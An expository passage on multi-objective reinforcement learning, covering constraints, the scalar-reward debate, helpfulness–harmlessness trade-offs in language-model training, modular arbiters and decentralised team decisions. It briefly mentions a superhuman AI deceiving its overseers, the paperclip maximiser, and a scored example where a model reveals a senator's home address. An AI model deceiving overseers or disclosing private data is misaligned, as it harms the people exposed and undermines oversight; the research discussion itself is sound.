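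This is the right answer to the problem as stated, because it satisfies the limit and gives more relief than the medium dose's 4. But seven patients in ten have an alertness of 0, so a doctor who wanted every patient to score at least 3 has set the wrong constraint. Similarly, a limit on total risk across many decisions can be met even when some of those decisions are very risky.

During learning, the policy can violate the limit until λ has risen far enough, which matters if the agent is training in the real world. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing and the main objective eventually has no influence.

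### Is a single reward enough?

Some researchers argue that agents don't need vector-valued rewards. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities could arise from maximising a reward. Their reward is a single number, which they said could represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised approach and preferred a general solution that would cover special cases too. They gave the example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

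In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI, and found that all of them require an agent to weigh several factors that may conflict. They concluded that maximising a single expected utility is poorly suited to weighing such factors. To make agents safer, they proposed that agents keep a vector of utilities and choose actions by a non-linear rule.

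Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and his co-authors in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so the multi-objective problem is the general one. They also point out that weighted sums miss some efficient options and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. As evidence from biology, they cite animals' separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, whose importance changes with the animal's condition. They accept that evolution selects for reproduction alone, and that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, but they think it is more practical to build these objectives in.

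On safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They argue that explicit objectives make an agent safer in several ways:

- People find it easier to state several objectives than to fold everything they care about into one reward.
- An agent that has learned about each objective can switch to a new trade-off when people change their minds, without learning from scratch.
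- The agent can recognise a trade-off it has never met, such as a loose parrot in an automated factory, and shut down or ask a person.
- After an accident, reviewers can see which objective the agent sacrificed and for what.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot learned from a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. A reviewer can then ask whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave too much weight to avoiding the dog.

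Both position papers rest on argument rather than experiments, but later mathematical work has settled part of the dispute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of histories, including random mixtures of histories. They prove that a single reward can represent a goal exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard ones behind expected utility:

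- **Completeness:** the goal ranks any two mixtures, though it may rank them equally.
- **Transitivity:** the ranking has no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount factor for that step. The reward can then be calculated from the latest step alone, as standard reinforcement learning requires. If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a single reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

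These axioms show what each method in this section gives up. A doctor who maximises the expected value of min(relief, alertness) satisfies the first four, so a single reward would be enough if it could depend on running totals. Maximising the utility of expected returns violates independence, because the high dose and no drug each have a utility of 0 but an even mixture of them has a utility of 5.

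Strict priorities break continuity, because any chance of a gain on the top objective, however small, outweighs a guaranteed gain on a lower one. Constraints can break independence. Suppose average safety must be at least 0, policy A has a value of 1 and a safety score of 0, and policy B has a value of 2 and a safety score of −1. A is better than B because B violates the constraint. Policy C has a value of 0 and a safety score of 1. An equal mix of A and C has an average value of 0.5, while an equal mix of B and C has an average value of 1 and just meets the constraint, so the mix with B is now better. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of a goal.

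Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive the exact conditions under which a single reward that depends only on the latest step can express a multi-objective task. They find that most multi-objective tasks don't meet these conditions.

Rietz and colleagues turn a lexicographic problem into a single reward, which only seems to contradict this. Their reward is −∞ for forbidden actions, while ordinary rewards are finite. It also depends on values the agent has to learn first, so a designer couldn't have written it down at the start.

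Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single reward of the usual kind can't express every goal. Defenders of the single reward can reply that a rational goal shouldn't break the axioms. That reply is plausible for the independence axiom when only a few pounds are at stake, but less plausible for someone who wants a hard limit on deaths, whatever the benefits.

The safety argument has weaker support. A system with explicit objectives still needs thresholds, slack or limits, and badly chosen slack can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight. The system can also leave out an objective that matters. The argument that explicit objectives help reviewers is more convincing, because reviewers can check the separate values, provided that the agent has estimated them correctly. Vamplew and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee a superhuman system even with explicit objectives, since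 it might deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow.

### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers of language models have to make this trade-off. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful.

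The simplest approach is to train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that such models often did worse than models trained on one objective alone. They also identified neurons associated with each objective that promote it and often suppress the other. Some of the conflict therefore arises in the reward model, before the language model is trained on its scores.

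Separate scores show how large a particular trade-off is. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples from two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. One is a phishing request, which asks for help with a fake website that would steal people's personal data.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A senator's home address** | gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
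| | declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| **A phishing website** | declines, offers legitimate guidance | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| | only declines | −5.06 | 18.50 |

The best responses are presumably to withhold the address and, for the phishing request, to offer the legitimate guidance. A weighted sum picks both if helpfulness has between 27% and 82% of the weight. Above that range it reveals the address, and below it the phishing request gets a bare refusal. Strict priority for harmlessness also produces the bare refusal, which scores 18.50 on harmlessness against 12.31 for the guidance. A slack of 7 corrects this and still protects the address, as does a harmlessness threshold of 0. These two examples are easy for every method except strict priority without slack, but a weight or slack that works with one pair of scoring models may fail with another pair that uses different scales.

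Some apparent conflicts aren't real trade-offs. The same paper describes two refusals with the same ending. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores ranked them in opposite orders only because they were phrased differently. A developer who pays people to settle such disagreements learns little about how to balance the objectives, so the paper separates these cases from informative conflicts, in which the responses differ in kind.

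Other developers use constraints. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, scores helpfulness and harm separately and maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, using a Lagrange multiplier. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces two algorithms for this problem and proves that they converge to a global optimum, even when conversations vary in length. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues for constraints over improvised weights. It treats helpfulness as a comparison between two responses, but judges the safety of each response against a fixed standard. A fixed standard makes sense for safety because the less harmful of two dangerous answers is still dangerous. A limit on average harm has the same weakness as the doctor's limit on average alertness, since many harmless conversations can offset a few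 very harmful ones.

A developer can also leave the balance to the user. *One Model for All* (2026) trains one model to respond to different preferences by putting a number for each objective in front of the user's question. Changing the balance then requires a different prompt instead of a new round of training. The experiments used Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, with scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Small reward models based on GPT-2 provided the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and the responses in the evaluation were at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so the results may not carry over to long conversations with current models.

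The measured trade-off also depends on how each objective is scored. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studies how training on several objectives can improve some at the expense of others. It mostly scores responses with simple rules, to avoid errors from learned reward models. The helpfulness score is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Another objective is conciseness, and these two inevitably conflict because one rewards longer answers and the other shorter ones. The paper defends the word count by citing evidence that most of the gains from training for helpfulness come from longer responses.

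Its harmlessness score comes from a classifier that detects toxic language. In one of the datasets, the model already scored 0.999 before training, so training could barely improve it. Polite instructions for a crime would also score well. These experiments can show how objectives interfere during training, but they are weak evidence about the conflict between helping users and preventing harm.

Weighted sums can work well when one objective clearly matters more. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of F + 0.25P, where F measures how well the answer matches the correct one and P measures progress in finding the right information. Both run from 0 to 1, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. When two answers are closer in correctness, the less correct one can score higher. An answer with F = 0.6 and P = 0 scores 0.6, while one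 with F = 0.4 and P = 1 scores 0.65.

The bonus is useful because the training method compares several attempts at the same question. If all five attempts are equally wrong, the answer score does not distinguish them, but the bonus still favours those that found more of the right information. A lexicographic rule, which would use the bonus only to break ties, would do the same without ever ranking a worse answer above a better one. No positive weight on P can guarantee this when F varies continuously, because the scores of two answers may differ by less than the bonus, however small it is.

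The difference between weights and priorities also matters when a language model receives conflicting instructions. For example, a company may tell its customer-service model to be as helpful as possible and never to reveal other customers' data. A tester could ask for another customer's address several times, with a more urgent reason each time, from a misdelivered parcel to a medical emergency. A model that weighs the two instructions should reveal the address once the reason is urgent enough, while a model that always puts privacy first should refuse every time. If the tester gave only the parcel as a reason, both models would refuse and look equally safe.

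## Combining the recommendations of separate modules

A designer with several objectives can also build the agent from modules, each of which learns its own part of the task from its own reward. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, an arbiter has to turn the modules' recommendations into a single choice.

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid that must find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner must handle 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a wolf module only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 625 states. Each additional object multiplies the single learner's states by 25, but the modular agent needs only one more module.

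### Adding the values

The standard design dates from 2003, when Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that each module should report the long-term value of every action, judged by its own reward. The arbiter adds the values and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + … + Qₙ(s,a)

VDN uses a similar sum across agents that each choose their own action, but here all the modules evaluate the same action. Suppose the rabbit also needs water and has three possible moves.

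| Move | Food | Water | Wolf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 4 | 4 | −10 | −2 |
| **East** | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| **South** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

East has the highest total, although no module ranks it first. An arbiter that received only each module's top-ranked move would receive north and south, and would have no reason to consider east. Russell and Zimdars's design can find such compromises because the modules report values instead of recommending actions.

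### The illusion of control

Errors in the modules' values carry over into the total. Modules often learn by Q-learning, which estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each module judges which next action is best by its own reward alone, so it values actions as if it alone would control the agent from the next step on. This error is known as the illusion of control.

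*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this error can stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose an agent stands on an open grid with three goals, each worth 1 and each two steps away, to the north, east and west. It can't move diagonally. The discount factor is 0.9, so a goal is worth 1 if reached on the first step, 0.9 on the second, 0.81 on the third and 0.729 on the fourth.

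- **Staying put:** each module assumes that the agent will then walk straight to that module's goal and reach it on the third step. The total is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43.
- **Moving north:** the agent would reach the northern goal on the second step, but the other two are now further away, and it would reach either of them on the fourth step at the earliest. The total is 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358.

Moving east or west also scores 2.358, so the agent stays. The situation is the same at the next step, so the agent stays there forever and collects nothing. Each module's plan would work alone, but the agent can't carry out all three at once.

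In Laroche and colleagues' version, the agent stays in place by walking into a wall to the south. With a discount factor of γ, they calculate a value of 3γ² for staying and γ + 2γ³ for moving, so staying has the higher value whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1.

If the agent were moved one step north, it would go back to the centre, because going back scores 2.43 and continuing to the northern goal scores 1 + 2 × 0.656 = 2.31. The agent can also get stuck when the goals are not equally good. If two goals are worth 10 and 8, and the agent could reach either one immediately and end the task, waiting scores 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, while taking the better goal scores 10. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but they point out that random choices would not help here.

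The arbiter adds up the values of each module's best future, Σ max Qᵢ, but the agent can have only one future, which is worth at most max Σ Qᵢ. The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every module.

### Learning what the arbiter will do

Russell and Zimdars's remedy is to train the modules with Sarsa, a method that uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the module's favourite. If the arbiter's choice in the next state s′ is a*, each module learns

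Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a*),

averaged over whatever is random. The arbiter chose a* because it has the highest total, so adding these equations gives

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the whole task, and an agent that solves it has the best policy for the total reward.

In the three-goal example, staying earns no reward and leads to more staying, so each full update multiplies its value by 0.9. The first update lowers the total from 2.43 to 2.187, which is below the score for moving. The modules also overvalue the neighbouring squares, but further learning corrects those values too. The best route reaches the goals on steps 2, 6 and 10, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ = 1.88, and staying first delays each goal by a step.

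| Action | Value if each module had control | Value under the best joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2.43 | 1.69 |
| **Move towards a goal** | 2.36 | 1.88 |

Laroche and colleagues prove that this kind of learning reaches the best policy if every module sees the full state. That condition weakens the main advantage of modules, which is that each can ignore most of the state. A module that sees only its own goal can't predict the arbiter's next move, because that move also depends on the other goals.

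One experiment tested how much this matters in a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agent gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 whenever one of two ghosts touches it. With 75 possible fruit positions, the game has about 10²⁸ states. Each fruit position had its own module, which saw only the agent's position and whether a fruit was there.

With Q-learning modules and a discount of 0.9, the agent walked to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came near. Lowering the discount to 0.4 produced nearly optimal play. With a discount of 0.9 and modules that learned under the arbiter's policy, the agent also played nearly optimally but took slightly longer to finish the game. The proof did not apply to these modules, because their observations were too limited.

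A low discount is therefore a workable fix. Laroche and colleagues show that it is certain to prevent the trap if no reward is negative, the agent can undo every action, and the discount is at most 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third. But a low discount also makes the agent short-sighted. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit that the agent would reach on its tenth step adds less than 0.0003 to a module's value, so a little random noise in the rewards hides it. When Laroche and colleagues added such noise, the modules that learned under the arbiter's policy did better than the short-sighted ones, even when the noise in their rewards had 100 times the variance.

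A module can also assume that the agent's future actions will be random. This removes the trap, but it makes the agent too cautious near danger. Such an agent would avoid a bridge, because someone who walked at random would probably fall off. In the maze it rarely collected all the fruit.

In plain Q-decomposition, modules learn under the arbiter's policy, so each module's value settles at the reward of one kind that the agent can expect under that policy. A reviewer who wants to know why a robot swerved away from a dog needs this number. Q-learning would instead give the value for an imaginary robot that does nothing but avoid dogs. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022), which uses a more general version of the method, argues that the separate values mean nothing until the agent adds them together. That seems too strong for plain Q-decomposition.

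Separate values also let a designer change an agent's behaviour after training. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), each part of the value represents one kind of behaviour, and the user hides some parts from the agent when it decides. Hiding the wolf column in the table above would send the rabbit north. However, if the modules learned under the full arbiter, the food and water values are still based on later moves that the wolf module influences. If those values are exact, the masked agent would collect at least as much food and water as before, but retraining might let it collect more.

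### Votes, winners and bids

Other arbiters would send the rabbit elsewhere. If each module has one vote, north wins two to one, although it leads towards the wolf, because votes don't reflect how much each module stands to gain or lose.

In a winner-take-all design, the module with the most at stake decides alone. The wolf module's values span 10 points and the others span 4, so the wolf module decides, and the rabbit goes south and finds neither food nor water. Going south would make sense if every other direction were dangerous, but east is almost as safe.

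An arbiter can also choose the action whose lowest value is highest, which is again south. Bouton and colleagues describe this as the more cautious method for a car that must avoid several pedestrians. Adding the values gives equal weight to a pedestrian in danger and one who is safe, while the lowest value is the one for the pedestrian the action is most likely to harm.

If modules bid for control and each bids what it has at stake, the highest bidder wins and the result is the same as winner-take-all. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses one bidder for each action, and all the bidders work with the same reward. They compete in a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The winner then receives the reward from its action plus the discounted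 winning bid at the next step, as if it had sold the new situation to the next winner.

A bidder in such an auction gains nothing by exaggerating, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Its best bid is the long-term value of its action. In the rabbit's case, the bids would be −2, 5 and 0, so east would win and pay 0. The auction reaches the same answer as adding, but only because someone has already combined food, water and safety into one reward.

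This auction lets an agent relearn one decision without disturbing the others. Chang and colleagues trained agents on a task with three steps, then changed which action was best at the last step. The bidders adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a widely used method that trains the whole policy together, although both had learned the original task about equally fast. The task was deliberately tiny, and it tested separate decisions rather than conflicting goals.

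### When the scales can't be compared

Adding the values assumes that a point means the same in every module. Suppose a different programmer wrote the wolf module and made all its rewards ten times larger. The module would still rank the moves in the same order, with its values in the same proportions, but the totals would become −92 for north, −4 for east and 0 for south, so the rabbit would now go south. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied their wolf module's rewards by 10, an agent that added the values settled at a clearly lower score.

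Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no arbiter can fully solve this problem. They treat the modules as voters and apply Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. Simpkins and Isbell set out the argument as five conditions that a good arbiter should meet:

- **Universality:** it works with any set of modules.
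- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its preference between A and B depends only on how the modules value A and B.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the scale of one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all five conditions. Suppose a module values A at 5 and B at 3. If the unit and zero point of its scale are both arbitrary, its programmer could equally have written 500 and −20, so the arbiter can learn nothing from the size of the gap. The independence condition also prevents the arbiter from measuring the gap against a third action. The arbiter can therefore use only each module's ranking of the actions, and Arrow proved that rankings alone are not enough to meet the conditions.

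Majority voting may not produce a clear winner. Suppose one module ranks the actions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever action the arbiter picks, two modules rank the same alternative above it.

Rescaling every module's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them stops the choice from depending on each module's scale, but it breaks the independence condition. With the original table, the totals are 2 for north, 2.4 for east and 1 for south, so the rabbit goes east. Multiplying the wolf values by 10 doesn't change these totals. Now suppose the rabbit can also move west, into the wolf, which is worth −100 to the wolf module and 0 to the others. The wolf module's other values then rescale to between 0.9 and 1, so north scores 2.9 and east 2.49, and the rabbit goes north.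 Adding an option that the rabbit would never take has changed its choice between north and east.

If the modules' scales can be compared, scale invariance is unnecessary and adding the values meets the other four conditions. The scales can be compared when one designer divides a known total reward among the modules. Bhat and colleagues' argument applies to modules with different, possibly conflicting goals, which they consider more realistic.

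Partial comparisons can also be enough. If all values are positive and zero means the same for every module, the arbiter can multiply the values instead of adding them. Multiplying one module's values by ten then multiplies every product by ten, so the order stays the same. This arbiter lacks universality because it can't handle negative values such as the wolf module's.

Bhat and colleagues propose dropping the non-dictatorship condition and letting a special module, with its own representation of the agent's overall goal, decide. A strict priority order is also a kind of dictatorship, since the top module's preference decides the action whenever it has one. Simpkins and Isbell implemented the proposal as an algorithm called Arbi-Q, whose arbiter learns which module to follow in each state. The arbiter's reward is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

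Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding the modules' values did when their scales matched, and its score didn't fall when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf rewards by 10. This is expected because the arbiter never receives the modules' values, and multiplying them doesn't change which action a module recommends. The test somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because the arbiter's reward was identical to the score the researchers used to compare the methods.

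The designer still has to decide how much food matters compared with safety, but now does so once, in the arbiter's reward, instead of adjusting every module. The drawback is that the agent can only follow one module's first choice, so in the table above Arbi-Q could send the rabbit north or south but never east. The arbiter may also need to see the full state. If so, it has to learn 15,625 × 2 values for the original rabbit with two modules, half as many as a single learner with four moves. Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q only on this small problem. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses how to combine the recommendations of modules that use deep neural networks.

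### Competing drives

Comparing scales is easier when the modules do similar jobs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent with four internal levels, like an animal's water or blood sugar. The levels fell steadily, and the agent had to keep each one near 5 by visiting four resources in different parts of a grid. It had to learn this in a single run of 30,000 steps.

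Dulberg and colleagues compared one large neural network with four smaller ones, one for each of the agent's needs, whose values the arbiter added. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and saw the same information. The single network learned better if it spent longer trying random actions at the start. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no such period. They suggest that the modules explore for one another, because when one need determines where the agent goes, the other modules learn about places they wouldn't have chosen.

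Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their targets, while the single network got worse at controlling them and didn't clearly recover.

This second result may be due more to the rewards than to the modules. Each module's reward was the fall in dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, but the single network's reward was the fall in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴). Once one level is stuck 15 away from its target, correcting an error of 1 in another level lowers the single network's total only from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The module responsible for the corrected level still receives a reward of 1. The single network may have failed because the change removed nearly all of its reward. A fairer comparison would give the single network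 the sum of the modules' rewards.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the illusion of control. Each module learned by Q-learning on its own reward. The researchers used a discount of 0.5 because it worked best for the single network, and at that discount staying and moving both score 0.75 in the three-goal example. At higher discounts, staying scores higher than moving, and the modular agent might lose its advantage unless its modules learn under the arbiter's policy.

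## Choosing without seeing the other choices

An arbiter receives every module's values before the agent acts. Separate agents that can't communicate have no arbiter, so each must act only on what it has seen itself. Economists have studied such groups since the 1950s, in works such as Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955). In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Since they all want the same result, any failure comes from poor coordination rather than conflicting motives.

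Each member of a team follows a policy, or rule. The members can agree on their rules in advance, or one designer can write them all, but each member then applies its rule without knowing what the others have seen or done.

### Best one at a time

Suppose two robots work at opposite ends of a warehouse and cannot communicate. At each moment a robot can sort parcels, which is worth 1, or push a heavy crate, which is worth 10 if both push and nothing if only one does. A robot can push only if its own end is clear. Each end is clear 80% of the time, independently of the other, and neither robot can see the other's end. Each robot therefore has two sensible rules, which are to always sort or to push whenever its end is clear.

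| | Robot 2 always sorts | Robot 2 pushes when clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 always sorts** | 2 | 1.2 |
| **Robot 1 pushes when clear** | 1.2 | 6.8 |

If both use the second rule, they push together 64% of the time, one pushes alone 32% of the time, and both sort 4% of the time. The average is 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 6.8.

If both robots always sort, they earn 2, less than a third of what they could, but a robot that changes its rule alone lowers the total to 1.2. Team theorists call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal. Mahajan and Yüksel define this in *Team Decision Theory* as meaning that no member can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. A pair is team-optimal if no change of rules would help, even if both members change at once. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* that a person-by-person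 optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which everyone has the same payoff. Every team optimum is such an equilibrium, but such an equilibrium need not be a team optimum.

A designer who improves one robot's rule at a time could therefore stop at 2, because changing either rule alone would not improve the result. The robots might leave the worse pair more easily. A robot whose end is clear should push if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other is pushing, so the worse pair lasts only while each robot is nearly certain that the other will sort.

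In some teams this can't happen. Mahajan and Yüksel cite Radner's result for teams with fixed observations and continuous choices, such as how much power each of two heaters should supply. If the cost is a smooth, convex function of the choices, any person-by-person optimum is optimal. Suppose the heaters supply u₁ and u₂, their combined target is 10 units, and the cost is (u₁ + u₂ − 10)² + u₁² + u₂². The best u₁ is (10 − u₂)/2, and the best u₂ is (10 − u₁)/2. The only pair that satisfies both is 10/3 each, which is also the pair with the lowest cost.

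This is because, for a smooth cost, the effect of a small joint change is the sum of the effects of small separate changes, and none of those helps at a person-by-person optimum. Convexity then rules out a better point further away. The argument doesn't apply to the robots because they can't push the crate a little.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

Agents that can't communicate sometimes do as well as they would if they could. Mahajan and Yüksel describe a team of two facing three possible situations. One member can recognise only the first and the other only the third. Their best decision rules have an expected loss of 0.3, and a single agent that recognised all three situations and made both decisions couldn't do better.

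*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) examines how hard it is to determine whether a team can always make an acceptable joint choice without exchanging messages. Which joint choices are acceptable depends on what all the members observe, so an agent that saw every observation could look one up. For two members with two options each, a fast method can determine whether there are decision rules that always produce an acceptable joint choice. The problem becomes NP-complete if one member has a third option or if a third member with two options joins. Minimising the expected cost is hard even for two members with two options each.

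The difficulty of finding good rules also depends on how the agents' observations are related. Suppose two sensors each send a one-bit signal to a centre, which must decide whether a target is present. If each sensor has ten possible readings, it has 2¹⁰ possible rules, so there are 1,048,576 pairs of rules. But if the readings are independent once we know whether the target is there, Tsitsiklis and Athans note that we need to consider only 11 threshold rules for each sensor, or 121 pairs. They advise allowing some messages even where a team could do without them, because finding rules that work without messages may take more work than sending the messages.

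All these problems involve one round of choices. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* calls them a static simplification of the harder case in which agents act repeatedly. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a model for that case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP). For m agents it consists of:

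- a set of states, one of which is the start
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent
- the probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a¹ to aᵐ
- a reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) that all the agents share
- the probability O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) that the agents then observe o¹ to oᵐ, where each agent sees only its own observation
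- the number of steps, T

A local policy gives an agent's action for every history of its own observations. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts after each of five observations must specify an action for each of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories, so it has 2⁶² local policies to choose from. Two such agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies.

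| Model | Who acts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Markov decision process** | one agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| **Partially observable (POMDP)** | one agent with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete |
| **Decentralised (DEC-POMDP)** | two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |

These results apply when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Known exact methods for the POMDP take exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the DEC-POMDP, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. Adding a second agent raises the complexity class,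 but adding more agents doesn't raise it further.

The proof uses a tiling game to show where the difficulty lies. The game has a large square grid and a set of tiles, with limits on which tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents is given the position of a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They lose a point if their answers couldn't both belong to one valid tiling, for example if the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't fit, or if both agents got the same square and named different tiles. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both answer from the same complete, valid tiling.

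A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million squares, but a position on it takes only 20 bits, so 40 steps are enough to reveal two positions. A short problem can therefore require rules with a million entries that must all be consistent with one another, and deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

The problem is easier in special cases, such as the one in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), where the agents' observations together determine the state, no agent affects another's movements or observations, and only the reward links them. This case is NP-complete, which is still hard, but much less so than the general problem. With no limit on the number of steps, finding the exact optimum of a DEC-POMDP is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. However, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives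 a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

### Copies with different inputs

The agents in the tiling proof need identical rules and differ only in what they observe. Copies of one program meet this condition automatically. Wei Dai posed a problem about such copies in 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. One copy receives the input 1 and the other receives the input 2. Each outputs A or B without communicating. Together they gain 20 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match.

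The theory with the bug was Dai's own updateless decision theory. It treats an agent as a program that may be running in several places, and it ranks outputs by what would happen in the world as a whole if the program produced them. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the first version, UDT1, as follows. On receiving the input X, the program gives each possible output Y the score

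EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X,Y,E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. The sum runs over every history E that the world might have, U(E) is the value of that history, and M(X,Y,E) is the probability of that history if the program were to return Y on input X. Dai calls M the program's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

This is enough when the copies receive the same input. If two of them play the game in the travel table, the output "Paris" sends both to Paris, for a payoff of 10, and "Rome" sends both to Rome, for 8, so UDT1 picks Paris. An agent that took the other's choice as given might have chosen Rome.

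With different inputs, the copy that received 1 scores its options as

- EU₁(A) = 20 × the probability that the program returns B on input 2, if it returns A on input 1
- EU₁(B) = 20 × the probability that the program returns A on input 2, if it returns B on input 1

UDT1 doesn't specify these probabilities. If M puts both at one half, A and B each score 10. Both copies face this tie, so if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both return A and gain nothing. If M assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning B, then A is correct, but only if the other copy assigns probability 1 to this copy returning A. Before this example changed his mind, Dai had assumed that the copies' individual choices would produce the best overall plan, because the copies run the same calculation and their outputs are correlated.

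His repair, UDT1.1, has the program choose a whole map from inputs to outputs before it makes any use of its own input. It scores each map f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) × U(E)

finds the map f\* with the highest score, and then returns f\*(X). There are only four maps.

| Map | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | EU(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | A | A | 0 |
| **f₂** | A | B | 20 |
| **f₃** | B | A | 20 |
| **f₄** | B | B | 0 |

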